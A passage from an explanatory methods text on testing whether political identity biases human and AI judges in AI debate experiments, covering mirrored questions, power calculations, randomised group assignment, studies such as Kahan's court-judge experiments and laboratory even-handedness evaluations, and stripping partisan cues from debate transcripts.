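The larger model also depends on how well prior belief is measured. Suppose a Democrat and a Republican both put the chance that the ban works at 30%, but the Democrat is guessing and the Republican has read about the subject for years. The strong study should move the Democrat further, and if the model includes only the 30%, the difference will look like an effect of party. Asking judges how sure they are of their estimate would reduce this error but probably not remove it.

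Researchers also have to decide what to measure about a judge's politics. A scale from liberal to conservative mostly captures beliefs and values. To measure political identity, researchers can ask judges, for example, whether criticism of their party feels like a personal insult. Two Republicans may hold the same views on guns but answer that question very differently. If the one more attached to the party responds less to unwelcome evidence, identity is a more plausible explanation than it would be for a difference between Republicans and Democrats.

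Most studies collect several verdicts from each judge. Some judges always side with the more confident debater, and some debates are lopsided. Researchers usually add a term to the regression for each judge, and often one for each debate, to account for these differences. Without the judge terms, the regression would treat ten verdicts from one judge as if they came from ten people.

### Votes on an online debate site

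Researchers compared verdicts from judges of different ideologies before AI debate experiments began. In *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion*, Durmus and Cardie (2018) studied debate.org, a website where people argued in writing and other users voted on who had done better. Voters could list their political and religious ideology on their profiles, and the voting form included questions about which side they agreed with before and after the debate.

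Earlier research in computational linguistics had tried to predict the winners of such arguments from the debaters' language. Durmus and Cardie tested a competing explanation, the voter's own ideology. They found that ideology mattered more than the debaters' language, and argued that studies of persuasion need to account for it.

The finding is a good reason to record judges' politics in any debate experiment, but it is weaker evidence that identity drives verdicts. Durmus and Cardie used ideology as a stand-in for prior beliefs, so their result can't separate the effect of political identity from that of prior beliefs. Voters also chose which debates to read and could look at the debaters' profiles. A conservative who voted for a conservative debater may have agreed with the arguments, trusted the person, or backed an ally. The debaters were also people with their own opinions, whereas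 AI debaters usually argue whichever side researchers assign.

### Judges with opposed beliefs about COVID-19

The closest study of AI debate is the COVID-19 experiment by Rahman and colleagues. They surveyed 650 people in the United States and selected 68 judges after several rounds of filtering. Half held mainstream scientific views and half were sceptical, which the researchers defined as believing that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks do not work.

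Each judge read a claim, said whether it was true or false, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. After three rounds of debate or consultancy, the judge answered again. Judges could not look at the sources the AI systems cited, so they had to rely on the arguments. Sessions averaged about 11 minutes. After removing incomplete and hurried sessions, the researchers had 448 sessions of consultancy and 448 of debate, split almost evenly between mainstream and sceptical judges.

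Judges were right 70.1% of the time after a debate, about 10 percentage points more often than after consultancy. For COVID-19 claims, the advantage was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for sceptical ones. The version of the paper published at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, also covers climate change claims and gives debate's advantage across the two subjects as 4% to 10%.

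Debate also brought judges' confidence closer to their accuracy. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and what turned out to be true. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Debate improved judges' score from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335, largely because judges became overconfident.

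To test whether the effect of belief depended on the procedure, the researchers used logistic regressions much like the one above, with accuracy as the outcome:

| Comparison | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream against sceptical judges, consultancy | 0.70 | 0.42 to 1.10 | 0.11 |
| Mainstream against sceptical judges, debate | 1.10 | 0.71 to 1.71 | 0.66 |
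| Interaction of belief and procedure | 1.55 | 0.87 to 2.74 | 0.13 |

Mainstream judges' odds of being right were 0.70 times those of sceptical judges in consultancy and 1.10 times in debate. Dividing 1.10 by 0.70 gives about 1.57, close to the interaction of 1.55 that the researchers estimated in a single model of all the sessions.

Rahman and colleagues suggest that debate may equalise the performance of the two groups. The data are consistent with that, but the interval for the interaction includes 1, so debate may not have changed the gap between the groups. The interval for consultancy also includes 1, so the groups may have performed equally well under consultancy. The evidence for debate's overall advantage is much stronger than the evidence that one group gained more from it than the other.

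Even the overall advantage is hard to interpret because of how the researchers recruited judges. All 51 debate judges had first taken part in the consultancy phase, and the researchers picked them for thoughtful engagement and well-explained reasoning. Some of the improvement may therefore come from practice or from keeping the better judges. Randomly assigning people to debate or consultancy would have ruled this out.

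The experiment also provides little evidence about political identity. The researchers grouped judges by their beliefs about COVID-19, which overlap with party in the United States but are not the same. They recorded whether each judge was liberal, moderate or conservative, but used this only as a control in the consultancy regression. In the debate regression they controlled instead for whether the judge lived in an urban, suburban or rural area, and the regression that tested the interaction included neither control. None of the three regressions tests whether debate changes the effect of a judge's politics.

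Some claims, such as the claim that hydroxychloroquine consistently helps patients in hospital, had an obvious political side, but many did not. These included claims about how flight helped bats evolve protection against viruses and whether men tend to have more antibodies than women after exposure. Including such claims would dilute any effect of political identity, because a judge's party has no position on them.

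Comparing accuracy between groups can also miss bias that affects both equally. Suppose each group is right 80% of the time when the true answer is congenial and 60% of the time when it is uncongenial. If half of the true answers favour each side, both groups will be right 70% of the time. A regression of accuracy on group would show no difference, even though both groups favour their own side. The regression can detect this bias if it includes a term for whether the true answer is congenial to the judge, or if its outcome is which side the judge chose instead of whether the judge was right.

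### Judges with mistaken beliefs about unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues studied mistaken beliefs that have much less to do with politics. Their ten topics were scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as supersonic passenger aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things). About half of the judges began with a correct general belief about their topic and half with a false one.

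For example, a judge might think that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. When asked about US policy in the 1970s, this judge would probably answer that the government was supporting exploratory research rather than restricting an existing market. The judge would then read a debate between the two answers and choose again. Each participant judged only one debate, so nothing learned in an earlier session could affect the verdict.

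Accuracy rose significantly after a debate, from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), while accuracy in consultancy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. A single judge could therefore correct a false belief after reading a short exchange, at least when no political group had a stake in the answer.

Some of the improvement in the debate condition may not reflect learning. Judges there started about 10 points below those in consultancy, and below the 50% that guessing would achieve. If a debate only made mistaken judges unsure enough to guess, accuracy would rise toward 50% without anyone learning the right answer. Guessing can't explain the rise from 50% to 57.6%. Finding a significant increase in one condition but not the other also doesn't directly test the difference between them. After the procedures, the two conditions were about 9 points apart.

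In another condition, judges read a debate on one claim and then answered a question about a different claim on the same topic. For example, a judge who had read about US policy on supersonic aircraft might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after it, but the interval ran from 49% to 67%, so the improvement may have been chance. The design could be useful for political questions, because a judge convinced by the evidence would probably revise related beliefs about guns, while one who sides with the ordinance only to support a party has no particular reason to. The related question would need to be one without a familiar party answer.

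Carro and colleagues also found that judges who were less confident at the start gained about 4 percentage points more from debate, though this difference was not statistically significant. If it is real, it complicates comparisons between parties, because Democrats and Republicans who differ in how sure they are of their views would gain different amounts from the same debate even if neither group was protecting its identity.

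The two studies differ in too many ways for a comparison to show that politics caused the sceptical judges' small gain. The COVID-19 judges gave several verdicts each, went through consultancy first and could ask the debaters questions. The studies also used different AI models and different kinds of claim. A fair comparison would put political and non-political questions in the same experiment, match them for difficulty and for how sure judges are of their answers, and assign them at random.

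### How many verdicts the test needs

Detecting an interaction takes far more data than detecting a simple difference. In the ordinance example, the researchers calculate how much the strong study moved Democrats and how much it moved Republicans, then subtract one from the other. Sampling error in each of the four percentages adds to the uncertainty of the result.

Suppose the researchers want to detect an interaction of 10 percentage points, and about 60% of judges side with the ordinance in each cell, meaning each combination of party and study. They use the usual 5% threshold for significance and want an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. The number of verdicts they need in each cell is approximately:

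n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 4 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.10² ≈ 750

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The product 0.6 × 0.4 is the variance of a single verdict, and the 4 reflects the four cells that contribute error. The last term is the square of the effect, so halving the effect quadruples the number of verdicts needed.

| Effect to detect | Verdicts per cell | Cells | Total verdicts |
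|---|---|---|---|
| 10-point difference between two groups | 380 | 2 | 750 |
| 10-point interaction | 750 | 4 | 3,000 |
| 5-point interaction | 3,000 | 4 | 12,000 |

The COVID-19 experiment had about 220 verdicts in each cell. The gains of 15.2 and 4.7 points differ by about 10 points. If the true interaction were that large, an experiment with 220 independent verdicts per cell and verdict rates near 60% would find a statistically significant interaction only about one time in three. The true interaction would need to be about 18 points for an 80% chance of a significant result. The lack of a significant interaction is therefore weak evidence that the groups responded to debate in the same way.

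Carro and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 200 participants, 20 in each of ten cells, to detect an interaction between procedure and prior belief, and they ended up with 507. They needed far fewer than 3,000 because they planned for what statisticians conventionally call a medium effect. In a design with four cells and verdict rates near 60%, a medium interaction would be about 49 percentage points. That figure does not carry over exactly to their design, which compares five procedures, but researchers who copied the calculation to study political bias could detect only a very large bias.

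If the same judges give several verdicts, more verdicts are needed, because two verdicts from one person tend to be similar. When every judge gives m verdicts in the same cell, the required number is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between one judge's verdicts. With eight verdicts per judge and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.7, so each cell needs about 1,280 verdicts from only 160 people.

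Researchers can also plan for each judge to decide two debates, one with a strong study and one with a weak study. Comparing a judge's two verdicts cancels out any constant tendency to favour gun control. The debates would have to be about different ordinances, since few people can judge the same one twice as if it were new.

The researchers also need many debates. If 3,000 people read the same two transcripts, the estimate will be precise, but only for those transcripts. A single sentence that annoys Republicans could produce the whole interaction.

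### Assigning identities at random

Even with 12,000 verdicts, researchers couldn't be sure that politics caused a difference between Republican and Democratic judges, because they can't assign party at random as they can the strong study. Democrats and Republicans also differ in age, religion, where they live, what they read and what they know about guns, and any of these could make them respond differently to the same study. Statistical controls can account only for the differences that researchers think of and measure well.

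Researchers can get around this by creating new groups and assigning people to them at random. In *Social Categorization and Intergroup Behaviour*, Tajfel, Billig and colleagues (1971) told schoolboys that they had been grouped by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, but actually assigned them at random. The boys then divided money among others whom they knew only by code number and group. They tended to favour their own group, even though they gained nothing personally by doing so.

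That experiment involved money rather than arguments, but the same method would work for AI debate. Researchers could randomly assign 760 people to a Red team or a Blue team and give each team a short task that builds some loyalty. They would then choose an unfamiliar question, such as whether a new way of storing grain reduces losses, and toss a coin to decide which team supports the new method and which opposes it. Everyone would learn the teams' positions before reading a debate on the question.

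Suppose 65% of the people on the supporting team side with the new method, compared with 55% of those on the opposing team. The two teams should have similar knowledge, values and prior beliefs, because people were assigned to them at random. Everyone also saw both teams' positions, so neither team had extra information. The 10-point gap would then be an effect of belonging to a team.

Random assignment also reduces the number of people needed, because a gap between randomly assigned teams is informative by itself, whereas researchers can interpret a gap between Democrats and Republicans only by testing for an interaction. Detecting a 10-point gap takes about 380 people in each team. Researchers would need the larger sample only to test whether the gap was smaller in debate than in consultancy.

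This method has two main difficulties. First, participants may assume that their own team has better judgement, and so might treat its position as evidence. Telling them that the teams and positions are random would remove any good reason to do this, but might also weaken their loyalty. Second, that loyalty is likely to be much weaker than attachment to a party. A Republican who supports a handgun ban might lose friends over it, which wouldn't happen to a participant who disagrees with the Red team about grain storage. A gap between the teams would therefore show that group membership can sway a debate's verdict, but the absence of a gap would be weak evidence about real partisans.

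Another option is to keep the judges' real parties and randomise how much they think about them. Half of the judges could answer questions about their party before reading the ordinance debate, and the other half afterwards. The stakes are then more realistic, and the reminder is still assigned at random. But thinking about a party may also bring its arguments to mind, so a judge who becomes more hostile to the ordinance might be protecting an identity or might only have remembered a good objection.

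## Mirrored questions that reveal a double standard

Researchers can test whether group membership sways verdicts by assigning judges to random teams, but this does not show how strongly real Democrats and Republicans favour their own side. To measure that, they can give Democratic and Republican judges mirrored questions, two versions of a question that differ only in which political group the answer favours, and keep the arguments the same. Judges who change their verdicts when the favoured group changes are applying a double standard.

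### A mirrored pair and its score

Suppose the city adopts the ordinance, which bans carrying a concealed handgun in any "public place". Police then fine a volunteer who carried one while guarding a party's campaign office at night. The volunteer never left the office parking lot, so the case depends on whether the lot is a public place. One AI system argues that it is, because it has no gate and anyone can drive in. The other argues that it isn't, because the land is private and a sign reserves it for staff. The judges all read the same transcript, except that half are told the office is Republican and half are told it is Democratic.

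In this invented result, the following shares of judges find that the volunteer broke the law:

| Judges | Republican office | Democratic office | Extra harshness toward the other party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 70% | 55% | 15 points |
| Republicans | 40% | 50% | 10 points |

The double-standard score is the average of the last column:

score = [(70 − 55) + (50 − 40)] / 2 = 12.5 points

The 12.5-point figure is also half the difference between two partisan gaps. Democrats are 30 points more likely than Republicans to find a violation when the office is Republican, but only 5 points more likely when it is Democratic, so the gaps differ by 25 points.

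If every judge sided with their own party regardless of the arguments, the score would be 100. A score of 12.5 means that, on balance, about one verdict in eight is identity-driven, in that it depends on which party's volunteer was involved. The score can't be used to identify which judges gave those verdicts.

Across both versions, Democrats find a violation more often than Republicans (62.5% against 45%). They may be stricter about guns, or may read "public place" more broadly. Neither tendency would affect the score, because each would raise the Democrats' figures equally in both versions.

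A difference between the versions that affects all judges equally also cancels out of the score. Suppose the Democratic office sounds slightly more private, which makes all judges 2.5 points less likely to find a violation there. Without that difference, both parties would show a double standard of 12.5 points. The score would be the same, but Democrats would no longer appear more biased than Republicans. A single mirrored pair is therefore much better at detecting a double standard than at showing which party has the larger one.

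The design also needs fewer judges than the test with weak and strong studies, because the parties move in opposite directions. If each shifts by 10 points, the interaction is 20 points, and by the earlier formula each cell needs about 190 verdicts instead of 750. Each judge should read only one version, since anyone who saw both would notice the swap and try to be consistent. Researchers could run the same pair in debate and in consultancy to see whether an opposing debater reduces the score, though comparing two scores would take more judges.

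### Court judges, lawyers and the public

The most thorough use of this design comes from law rather than AI debate. Kahan and colleagues recruited 253 state court judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the US public. About half of the court judges heard trials and half heard appeals. Everyone imagined being a court judge and ruled on two cases in which the wording of a law was ambiguous.

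In the littering case, a law banned leaving junk or debris in a wildlife preserve. The defendants had left 400 reusable water containers in the desert near the Mexican border and planned to come back and refill them. Half of the participants read that the defendants were aid workers leaving water for people entering the country illegally. The other half read they were construction workers building a border fence who meant to drink the water themselves.

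In the disclosure case, a police officer told a family planning center that a job applicant secretly belonged to a group on the other side of the abortion debate. The law made it a crime to "knowingly violate" a ban on leaking such confidential information. The officer knew the information was confidential but claimed not to know about the ban, so participants had to decide whether that ignorance was a defence. In one version the center offered free information on birth control and abortion services, and in the other it was a religious center that counselled women on alternatives to abortion.

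Kahan and colleagues sorted people by cultural outlook instead of party, using four statements about equality and government interference. One scale runs from hierarchical (comfortable with clear ranks of authority) to egalitarian, and the other from individualist to communitarian (seeing people's welfare as a shared responsibility). Participants responded to these statements last, so that they would not be reminded of their loyalties before they ruled. The scales overlap only modestly with left and right, so the results apply to group outlooks more broadly, not just to party attachment.

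Members of the public showed a double standard in the littering case. Among hierarchical individualists, 77% found a violation by the aid workers but only 41% found one by the construction workers. The pattern was reversed among egalitarian communitarians, at 52% for the aid workers and 74% for the construction workers. Averaging the differences of 36 and 22 points gives a score of 29.

The table shows the researchers' estimates for each group, in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals. A positive number means people were more likely to find a violation when that ruling suited their outlook.

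| Group | Littering | Disclosure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 29 ± 9 | 16 ± 9 | 22 ± 6 |
| Law students | 8 ± 20 | 15 ± 18 | 12 ± 14 |
| Lawyers | −1 ± 22 | 5 ± 19 | 2 ± 14 |
| Court judges | −6 ± 20 | −5 ± 14 | −5 ± 12 |

The students' littering verdicts show why it matters to compare two groups. Hierarchical individualist students were 27 points more likely to find a violation by the aid workers than by the construction workers. That gap alone would overstate their bias, because egalitarian communitarian students were also harsher on the aid workers, by 11 points, even though this went against their outlook. The score is half the difference between 27 and 11, which is 8.

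Court judges were clearly less biased than the public, by an average of 27 points with a margin of error of 14, but it is less certain that they had no bias. Kahan and colleagues calculated that their data were 20 times as probable if court judges had no bias as if they had a 10-point bias, but less than three times as probable as if they had a 5-point bias. For lawyers, a 5-point bias fitted the data as well as no bias did. The students' average bias did not differ significantly from zero or from the public's, though a bias about half as large as the public's fitted best.

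Agreement among the professionals may also have hidden some bias. In the disclosure case, at least 82% of lawyers found a violation in each version, whichever of the two opposed outlooks they held. Only a confidence rating could have shown whether they became less sure when the ruling went against their outlook.

### What this suggests about training judges for debate

The same court judges disagreed along cultural lines when Kahan and colleagues asked how serious various risks were. Egalitarian communitarians were more worried about global warming than hierarchical individualists, and hierarchical communitarians were more worried about legalising marijuana than egalitarian individualists. Lawyers and students split in the same ways. The splits varied in size, but there was no sign that legal experience had reduced them.

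Kahan and colleagues conclude that professional judgement protects people from identity-protective reasoning only within their own field. They borrow the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn's idea of "situation sense". Lawyers learn through training and experience to notice the legally relevant features of a case, much as strong chess players learn to recognise a good position. In the littering case, a lawyer sees a question about whether a reusable container is debris, while other people see a dispute about immigration.

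The contrast between legal problems and risks is weaker evidence than it appears, because only the legal problems had mirrored versions. The split over global warming could come from different prior beliefs or sources, so researchers would need mirrored questions about global warming to test for bias.

The experiment also does not prove that training made the court judges even-handed. People do not enter law school at random, and those who become court judges may have been unusually even-handed beforehand. The students' intermediate score is consistent with an effect of training, but it is too imprecise to settle the question.

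Still, the results give some guidance for AI debate, where Irving and colleagues suggested training as a remedy for biased judges. A short general course in critical thinking is unlikely to be enough, since years of legal education did not bring court judges closer together on climate change. Training judges on the kind of question they will decide seems more promising. For the ordinance, they could practise judging many comparisons of cities, with feedback on which weaknesses matter. Researchers could train a random half of the judges this way, then use mirrored questions to compare the two halves on crime studies and on an unrelated subject such as school funding.

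Lawyers might be good judges of the debate about the parking lot, which closely resembles their ordinary work, but they have no obvious advantage in deciding whether the ban reduces shootings. Law also already has rules about which reasons count, whereas for many political questions debate organisers would have to write them.

### Fifty-one experiments on partisan bias

*At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018) combined 51 experiments involving 18,815 participants in the United States. In each experiment, people evaluated nearly identical information that either fit their views or went against them. In the classic example, from 1979, Lord, Ross and Lepper showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty invented studies of whether it deters murder. The researchers kept a study's method the same but reversed its result. Both sides rated the research as better when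 the result supported their view.

Across all the experiments, the average correlation between how congenial the information was and how favourably people rated it was 0.245. For a yes-or-no judgement that divides people evenly overall, about 62% would accept the information when it is congenial and 38% when it is not. The average was 0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives, a difference that could be due to chance. The average for the three experiments on gun control was 0.210.

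Ditto and colleagues estimated that the true correlation in a given experiment could be anywhere from about zero to 0.49, so the overall average is a poor forecast for any particular debate. That average may also be somewhat too high, because the correlation was smaller in unpublished studies (0.139) than in published ones (0.266).

One of the gun control experiments, by MacCoun and Paletz, shows that studying only one side can be misleading. The correlation was 0.270 for liberals, which suggests that they were biased. For conservatives it was −0.248, so they too preferred the version that suited liberals. The overall correlation was only 0.012. Perhaps one result seemed more believable to everyone.

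In *False Equivalence*, Baron and Jost (2019) objected to both the comparison of liberals with conservatives and the use of the word "bias". They argued that the original researchers had chosen issues and materials in ways that avoided differences between the two sides. They also argued that judging new information by prior beliefs can be rational, and that the term "bias" makes no sense without some standard of accuracy and consistency.

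Ditto and colleagues replied in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (2019). They pointed out that most of the original researchers were not comparing liberals with conservatives, so those researchers had little reason to hide a difference. On rationality, they relied on Kahan's point that prior beliefs should affect what people conclude from a study, but not how they judge its quality. The meta-analysis therefore included only experiments in which people evaluated the information itself, not those that measured only their general opinion afterwards. They added that psychologists accept the same design as evidence of racial bias, for example when people judge identical behaviour differently depending on a person's race.

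### When reversing the result also reverses the prior

The reply works against people who dismiss all unwelcome evidence, but it does not fully answer the objection, because when people are unsure whether a study is any good, a surprising result is itself a reason to doubt the study.

Suppose a judge thinks there is a 90% chance that handgun bans reduce shootings, and then reads a comparison of cities. The judge thinks the comparison is equally likely to be sound or flawed. A sound one always gives the right answer, while a flawed one is as likely to favour bans as not. Bayes' rule then gives:

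| Reported result | Probability that the comparison is sound | Probability that bans work |
|---|---|---|
| Bans reduce shootings | 64% | 96% |
| Bans do not reduce shootings | 17% | 75% |

This judge is unbiased and gives both results the same weight, since a favourable one multiplies the odds that bans work by 3 and an unfavourable one divides them by 3. Yet the judge thinks the same method is far more likely to be sound when it gives the expected result. A judge who starts at 10% would show the reverse pattern. If all the Democrats started at 90% and all the Republicans at 10%, their ratings of the comparison's soundness would produce a double-standard score of nearly 50 points, even with no influence from political identity.

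Judges' beliefs before and after the debate are therefore a better measure than their ratings of quality, as Gerber and Green argued. In this example, the beliefs would show that judges in both parties gave the evidence the same weight.

Tappin and colleagues call this design outcome switching, and argue that it often violates excludability. This is the assumption that random assignment affects people's reasoning only through political motivation, and researchers need it to isolate that motivation's effect. But reversing a study's result changes both whether the result is politically welcome and whether it agrees with what people already believe. If ratings then change, either could be the cause. They raise a similar objection to experiments that change which party endorses a policy, because the endorsement may also change how much people trust the information.

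This problem affects the parking lot case less. Few judges have a prior belief about whether that lot is a public place, and those who do have no reason to revise it when they learn which party rents the office. Swapping the parties changes who benefits but not how plausible either answer is. In the terms used earlier, a judge's feelings about the party are extrinsic to the question.

The swap can mislead, because judges may make different assumptions about the people involved. In the littering case, someone could reasonably expect construction workers to take their containers home but expect containers left for strangers to stay in the desert. Members of the public found a violation in 65% of the aid worker cases and in only about half of the construction worker cases. An assumption that everyone shares doesn't affect the score. But if mainly hierarchical individualists expected the migrants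 to leave a mess, that belief would look like a double standard. In a debate, researchers could rule out such assumptions by stating in both versions that the defendants collect every container each week.

Choosing questions in which the party is incidental also limits what the test can show. Researchers can't mirror the question of whether to adopt the ordinance in this way, because Democrats and Republicans already favour opposite answers. A double standard about the parking lot would show that judges let party loyalty affect a decision where its effect is easy to isolate, but not how much of the split over the ordinance itself comes from loyalty.

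### AI models as judges

*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) tested AI models as jurors, using a partly mirrored design. An AI model wrote 500 disputed criminal cases, and a practising lawyer reviewed them. Twenty models then judged the cases while playing 12 jurors, each with a persona (a description of the juror's background and politics). The jurors ranged from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. Wu reports 432,000 decisions, although the design as described would produce 480,000.

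Each case had two possible defendants, and the evidence was the same for both. One defendant fitted a stereotype likely to win sympathy from people of a particular ideology, and the other contradicted it. For example, the second defendant might be a wealthy and successful person from a disadvantaged group. The models chose a verdict from a list of charges, and Wu converted each verdict to a severity score from 0 (not guilty) to 15.

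Before the defendants made any statement, nearly all the models treated the stereotypical defendant more leniently than the other defendant when the juror's politics matched the stereotypical defendant's background, and more harshly when the two were opposed. A double standard would produce this pattern. Conservative jurors also gave more severe verdicts than liberal jurors overall, but that difference alone is not a double standard, and neither is Democrats' greater strictness about guns.

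The pairs are not true mirrors. The second defendant in each pair contradicts a stereotype instead of belonging to the opposing political side, and a detail such as wealth could matter to guilt, for instance by making a financial motive less likely. Some jurors also heard statements from the defendants, but these are even harder to compare because each defendant gave a different one.

The models were also told to play people with particular politics, so the results are better evidence of how models portray partisans than of how a model judges without a persona. Developers who use personas to imitate a politically mixed panel of judges may get more partisanship than real people would show. They could check for this by comparing the personas' double-standard scores with those of human judges on the same pairs.

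A model with no persona is easier to test in one respect because, unlike a person, it can judge both versions of a pair in separate sessions, with no memory of the other. If it judged 200 pairs like the parking lot case and found a violation by 58% of the Republican volunteers and 52% of the Democratic ones, it would be 6 percentage points harsher on Republicans. But without a second group of judges for comparison, a real difference between the versions would not cancel out, so researchers would have to match the versions more carefully.

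### Paired prompts from AI laboratories

AI laboratories already use a related method to test whether their models are politically even-handed. For *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic gave six models 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The requests in each pair came from opposing political perspectives, such as one to argue for Democratic healthcare policy and one to argue for the Republican alternative. Another model graded whether the two replies were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence.

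| Model | Even-handedness score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

Newer models have replaced most of these, and the small differences among the top four mean little. The grader was Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models under test. It agreed with a GPT-5 grader on 92% of pairs, while human graders in a similar test agreed with each other on 85%. Agreement does not guarantee that a grade is right. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* notes that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair even though one reply was polite and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

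Other tests measure different signs of bias. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes an evaluation based on realistic ChatGPT conversations. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-5 was less biased than the company's earlier models. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) pairs subjects such as Obama and Reagan, asks models to argue for and against each, and compares the tone and helpfulness of the replies. *Clash of Languages* (2026) adapts Anthropic's grading method to test whether models refuse or hedge more when arguing against a position than for it, and reports that the models' neutrality changes with the language of the prompt.

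All of these tests examine what models write, so they are more informative about debaters than about judges. A model that writes a strong case for one party and a weak one for the other would make a debate lopsided before any judge read it. But a model that writes equally well for both sides could still favour one when judging. To test for this, laboratories would need to give the model mirrored debates and record its verdicts.

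### What makes a mirrored pair unfair

A pair is unfair if the swap changes something that ought to affect the verdict. Kahan and colleagues find this fault in an experiment by Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie that compared how court judges treated sympathetic and unsympathetic defendants. One case involved a law that allowed medical marijuana for a "serious or debilitating" condition. The sympathetic defendant had severe pain from bone cancer, while the unsympathetic one had occasional mild seizures that were not debilitating. Judges who treated the two differently may only have been applying the law.

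The cases for political opponents often differ in quality. Obama and Reagan held the same office but made different decisions in different circumstances, so an honest writer might praise one more than the other on a particular subject. Requests to argue that a vaccine is safe and that it is dangerous may be equally political even though the evidence for one is better. A test that rewards equal treatment would then penalise a model for being accurate. Baron and Jost's demand for a standard of accuracy is most persuasive in such cases.

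When a mirrored question reverses the policy, verdicts can also differ because of people's values. Suppose a debate asks whether a state may overrule a city's gun law. In one version the state cancels a city's handgun ban, and in the other it cancels a city's decision to allow handguns. Democrats who object only to the first may openly care more about gun safety than about which level of government decides, even if they seem hypocritical about local control. In that case, they would give the same verdicts if the parties traded positions on guns.

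Researchers can prevent many of these problems by having the AI systems debate the case once, with a placeholder for the party, and filling in the name afterwards. If the systems debated each version separately, they might produce better arguments for one side. It also helps, as before, to use many debates and to ask Democrats and Republicans beforehand which details should matter.

A third version of the question that mentions no party helps show the source of a double standard. Suppose 68% of Democrats find a violation when the volunteer is guarding a food bank, compared with the 70% who find one when the office is Republican and the 55% who do when it is Democratic. If the three settings are otherwise equivalent, most of the Democrats' double standard comes from leniency toward their own party rather than harshness toward the other.

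## Removing or changing political cues in the transcript

Mirrored questions work best when the party is incidental to the case, as with the campaign office's parking lot. In a debate over a whole policy, political signals can appear anywhere in the text. An AI system defending the handgun ordinance may praise Democratic mayors, cite a progressive think tank and call its opponents the gun lobby. These are identity cues, meaning words, labels or sources that signal a political group. Researchers can remove the cues from a transcript, keep the arguments, and have new judges decide the debate from the edited version. If Democrats and Republicans then disagree less, the cues caused part of the original disagreement.

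### Preparing a stripped transcript

Researchers begin by having a few Democrats and a few Republicans separately read the transcript and underline anything that shows which political group a speaker or source belongs to. Including both parties helps because people may not notice their own side's slogans. For example, a Democrat might read "gun safety" as a plain description, while a Republican might read it as a campaign phrase.

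An editor then replaces each marked phrase with neutral wording that keeps the factual content. In this invented passage, an AI system is arguing for the ordinance:

| Version | Passage |
|---|---|
| Original | Like other cities with Democratic mayors, ours needs common-sense gun safety. A progressive think tank compared 40 cities over ten years and found that shootings fell by 10% where bans passed. The gun lobby has no answer to these figures. |
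| Stripped | Like some other cities, ours needs a ban on carrying concealed handguns. A research group compared 40 cities over ten years and found that shootings fell by 10% where bans passed. Opponents of the ban have no answer to these figures. |
| Placebo | Our city needs common-sense gun safety, as other cities with Democratic mayors do. Over ten years, a progressive think tank studied 40 cities and saw a 10% drop in shootings where bans passed. To these figures, the gun lobby has no reply. |

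The stripped version removes the political cues but keeps the size of the study, its result and the claim that opponents have not answered it. The placebo version changes the wording and keeps every cue. Researchers need the placebo because any rewrite also changes tone and rhythm, which may sway judges for nonpolitical reasons.

An AI model that rewrites the transcript can add its own slant. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), researchers had AI models rewrite people's texts, then used classifiers, programs that sort texts into categories, to predict each writer's party. The classifiers labelled writers as Democrats more often after the rewriting, even when the writer was a Republican. Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) found in *Left, Right, or Center?* that nine models tended to pull news summaries toward the political centre. A model asked to strip political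 cues might therefore soften one side's case more than the other's. Using the same model for the placebo should make such slants easier to detect.

Before any judge sees the stripped transcript, other readers should try to guess the research group's politics from it. Suppose 100 readers guess whether the group leans Democratic or Republican, and 54 are right. Random guessing would give about 50, but the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so the true rate could be as high as 64%. Testing more readers would show more clearly whether the text still contains political cues.

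An AI model should try to guess as well, because party names are only the most obvious cues. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave two models arguments from debate.org, the site described earlier, written by 3,511 users who had stated their party. They scored the guesses on a scale where random guessing gets about 0.5 and perfect guessing gets 1. GPT-4o scored 0.685 using only arguments on topics other than politics and relying on its most confident guesses about each user. On religion alone it scored 0.742. Both models still did well after the researchers filtered out texts that might contain explicit political content. Some of the most revealing words were cultural references, such as Tesla and Taylor Swift. If the debate's judge is an AI model, it may pick up cues that human readers miss.

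Researchers also need to check that editing the cues hasn't changed the arguments. They can ask new readers, each of whom sees only one version, to list every claim and the evidence given for it. Researchers can then compare the lists. Accidental changes are easy to make. In Liu and colleagues' detective debates, the version meant to be wordy also contained an extra supporting reason, so if judges preferred it, the reason might have persuaded them rather than the length.

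### Reading the verdicts

Each judge reads one version, chosen at random. Suppose the following shares side with the ordinance:

| Version | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75% | 35% | 40 points |
| Placebo | 74% | 36% | 38 points |
| Stripped | 68% | 44% | 24 points |

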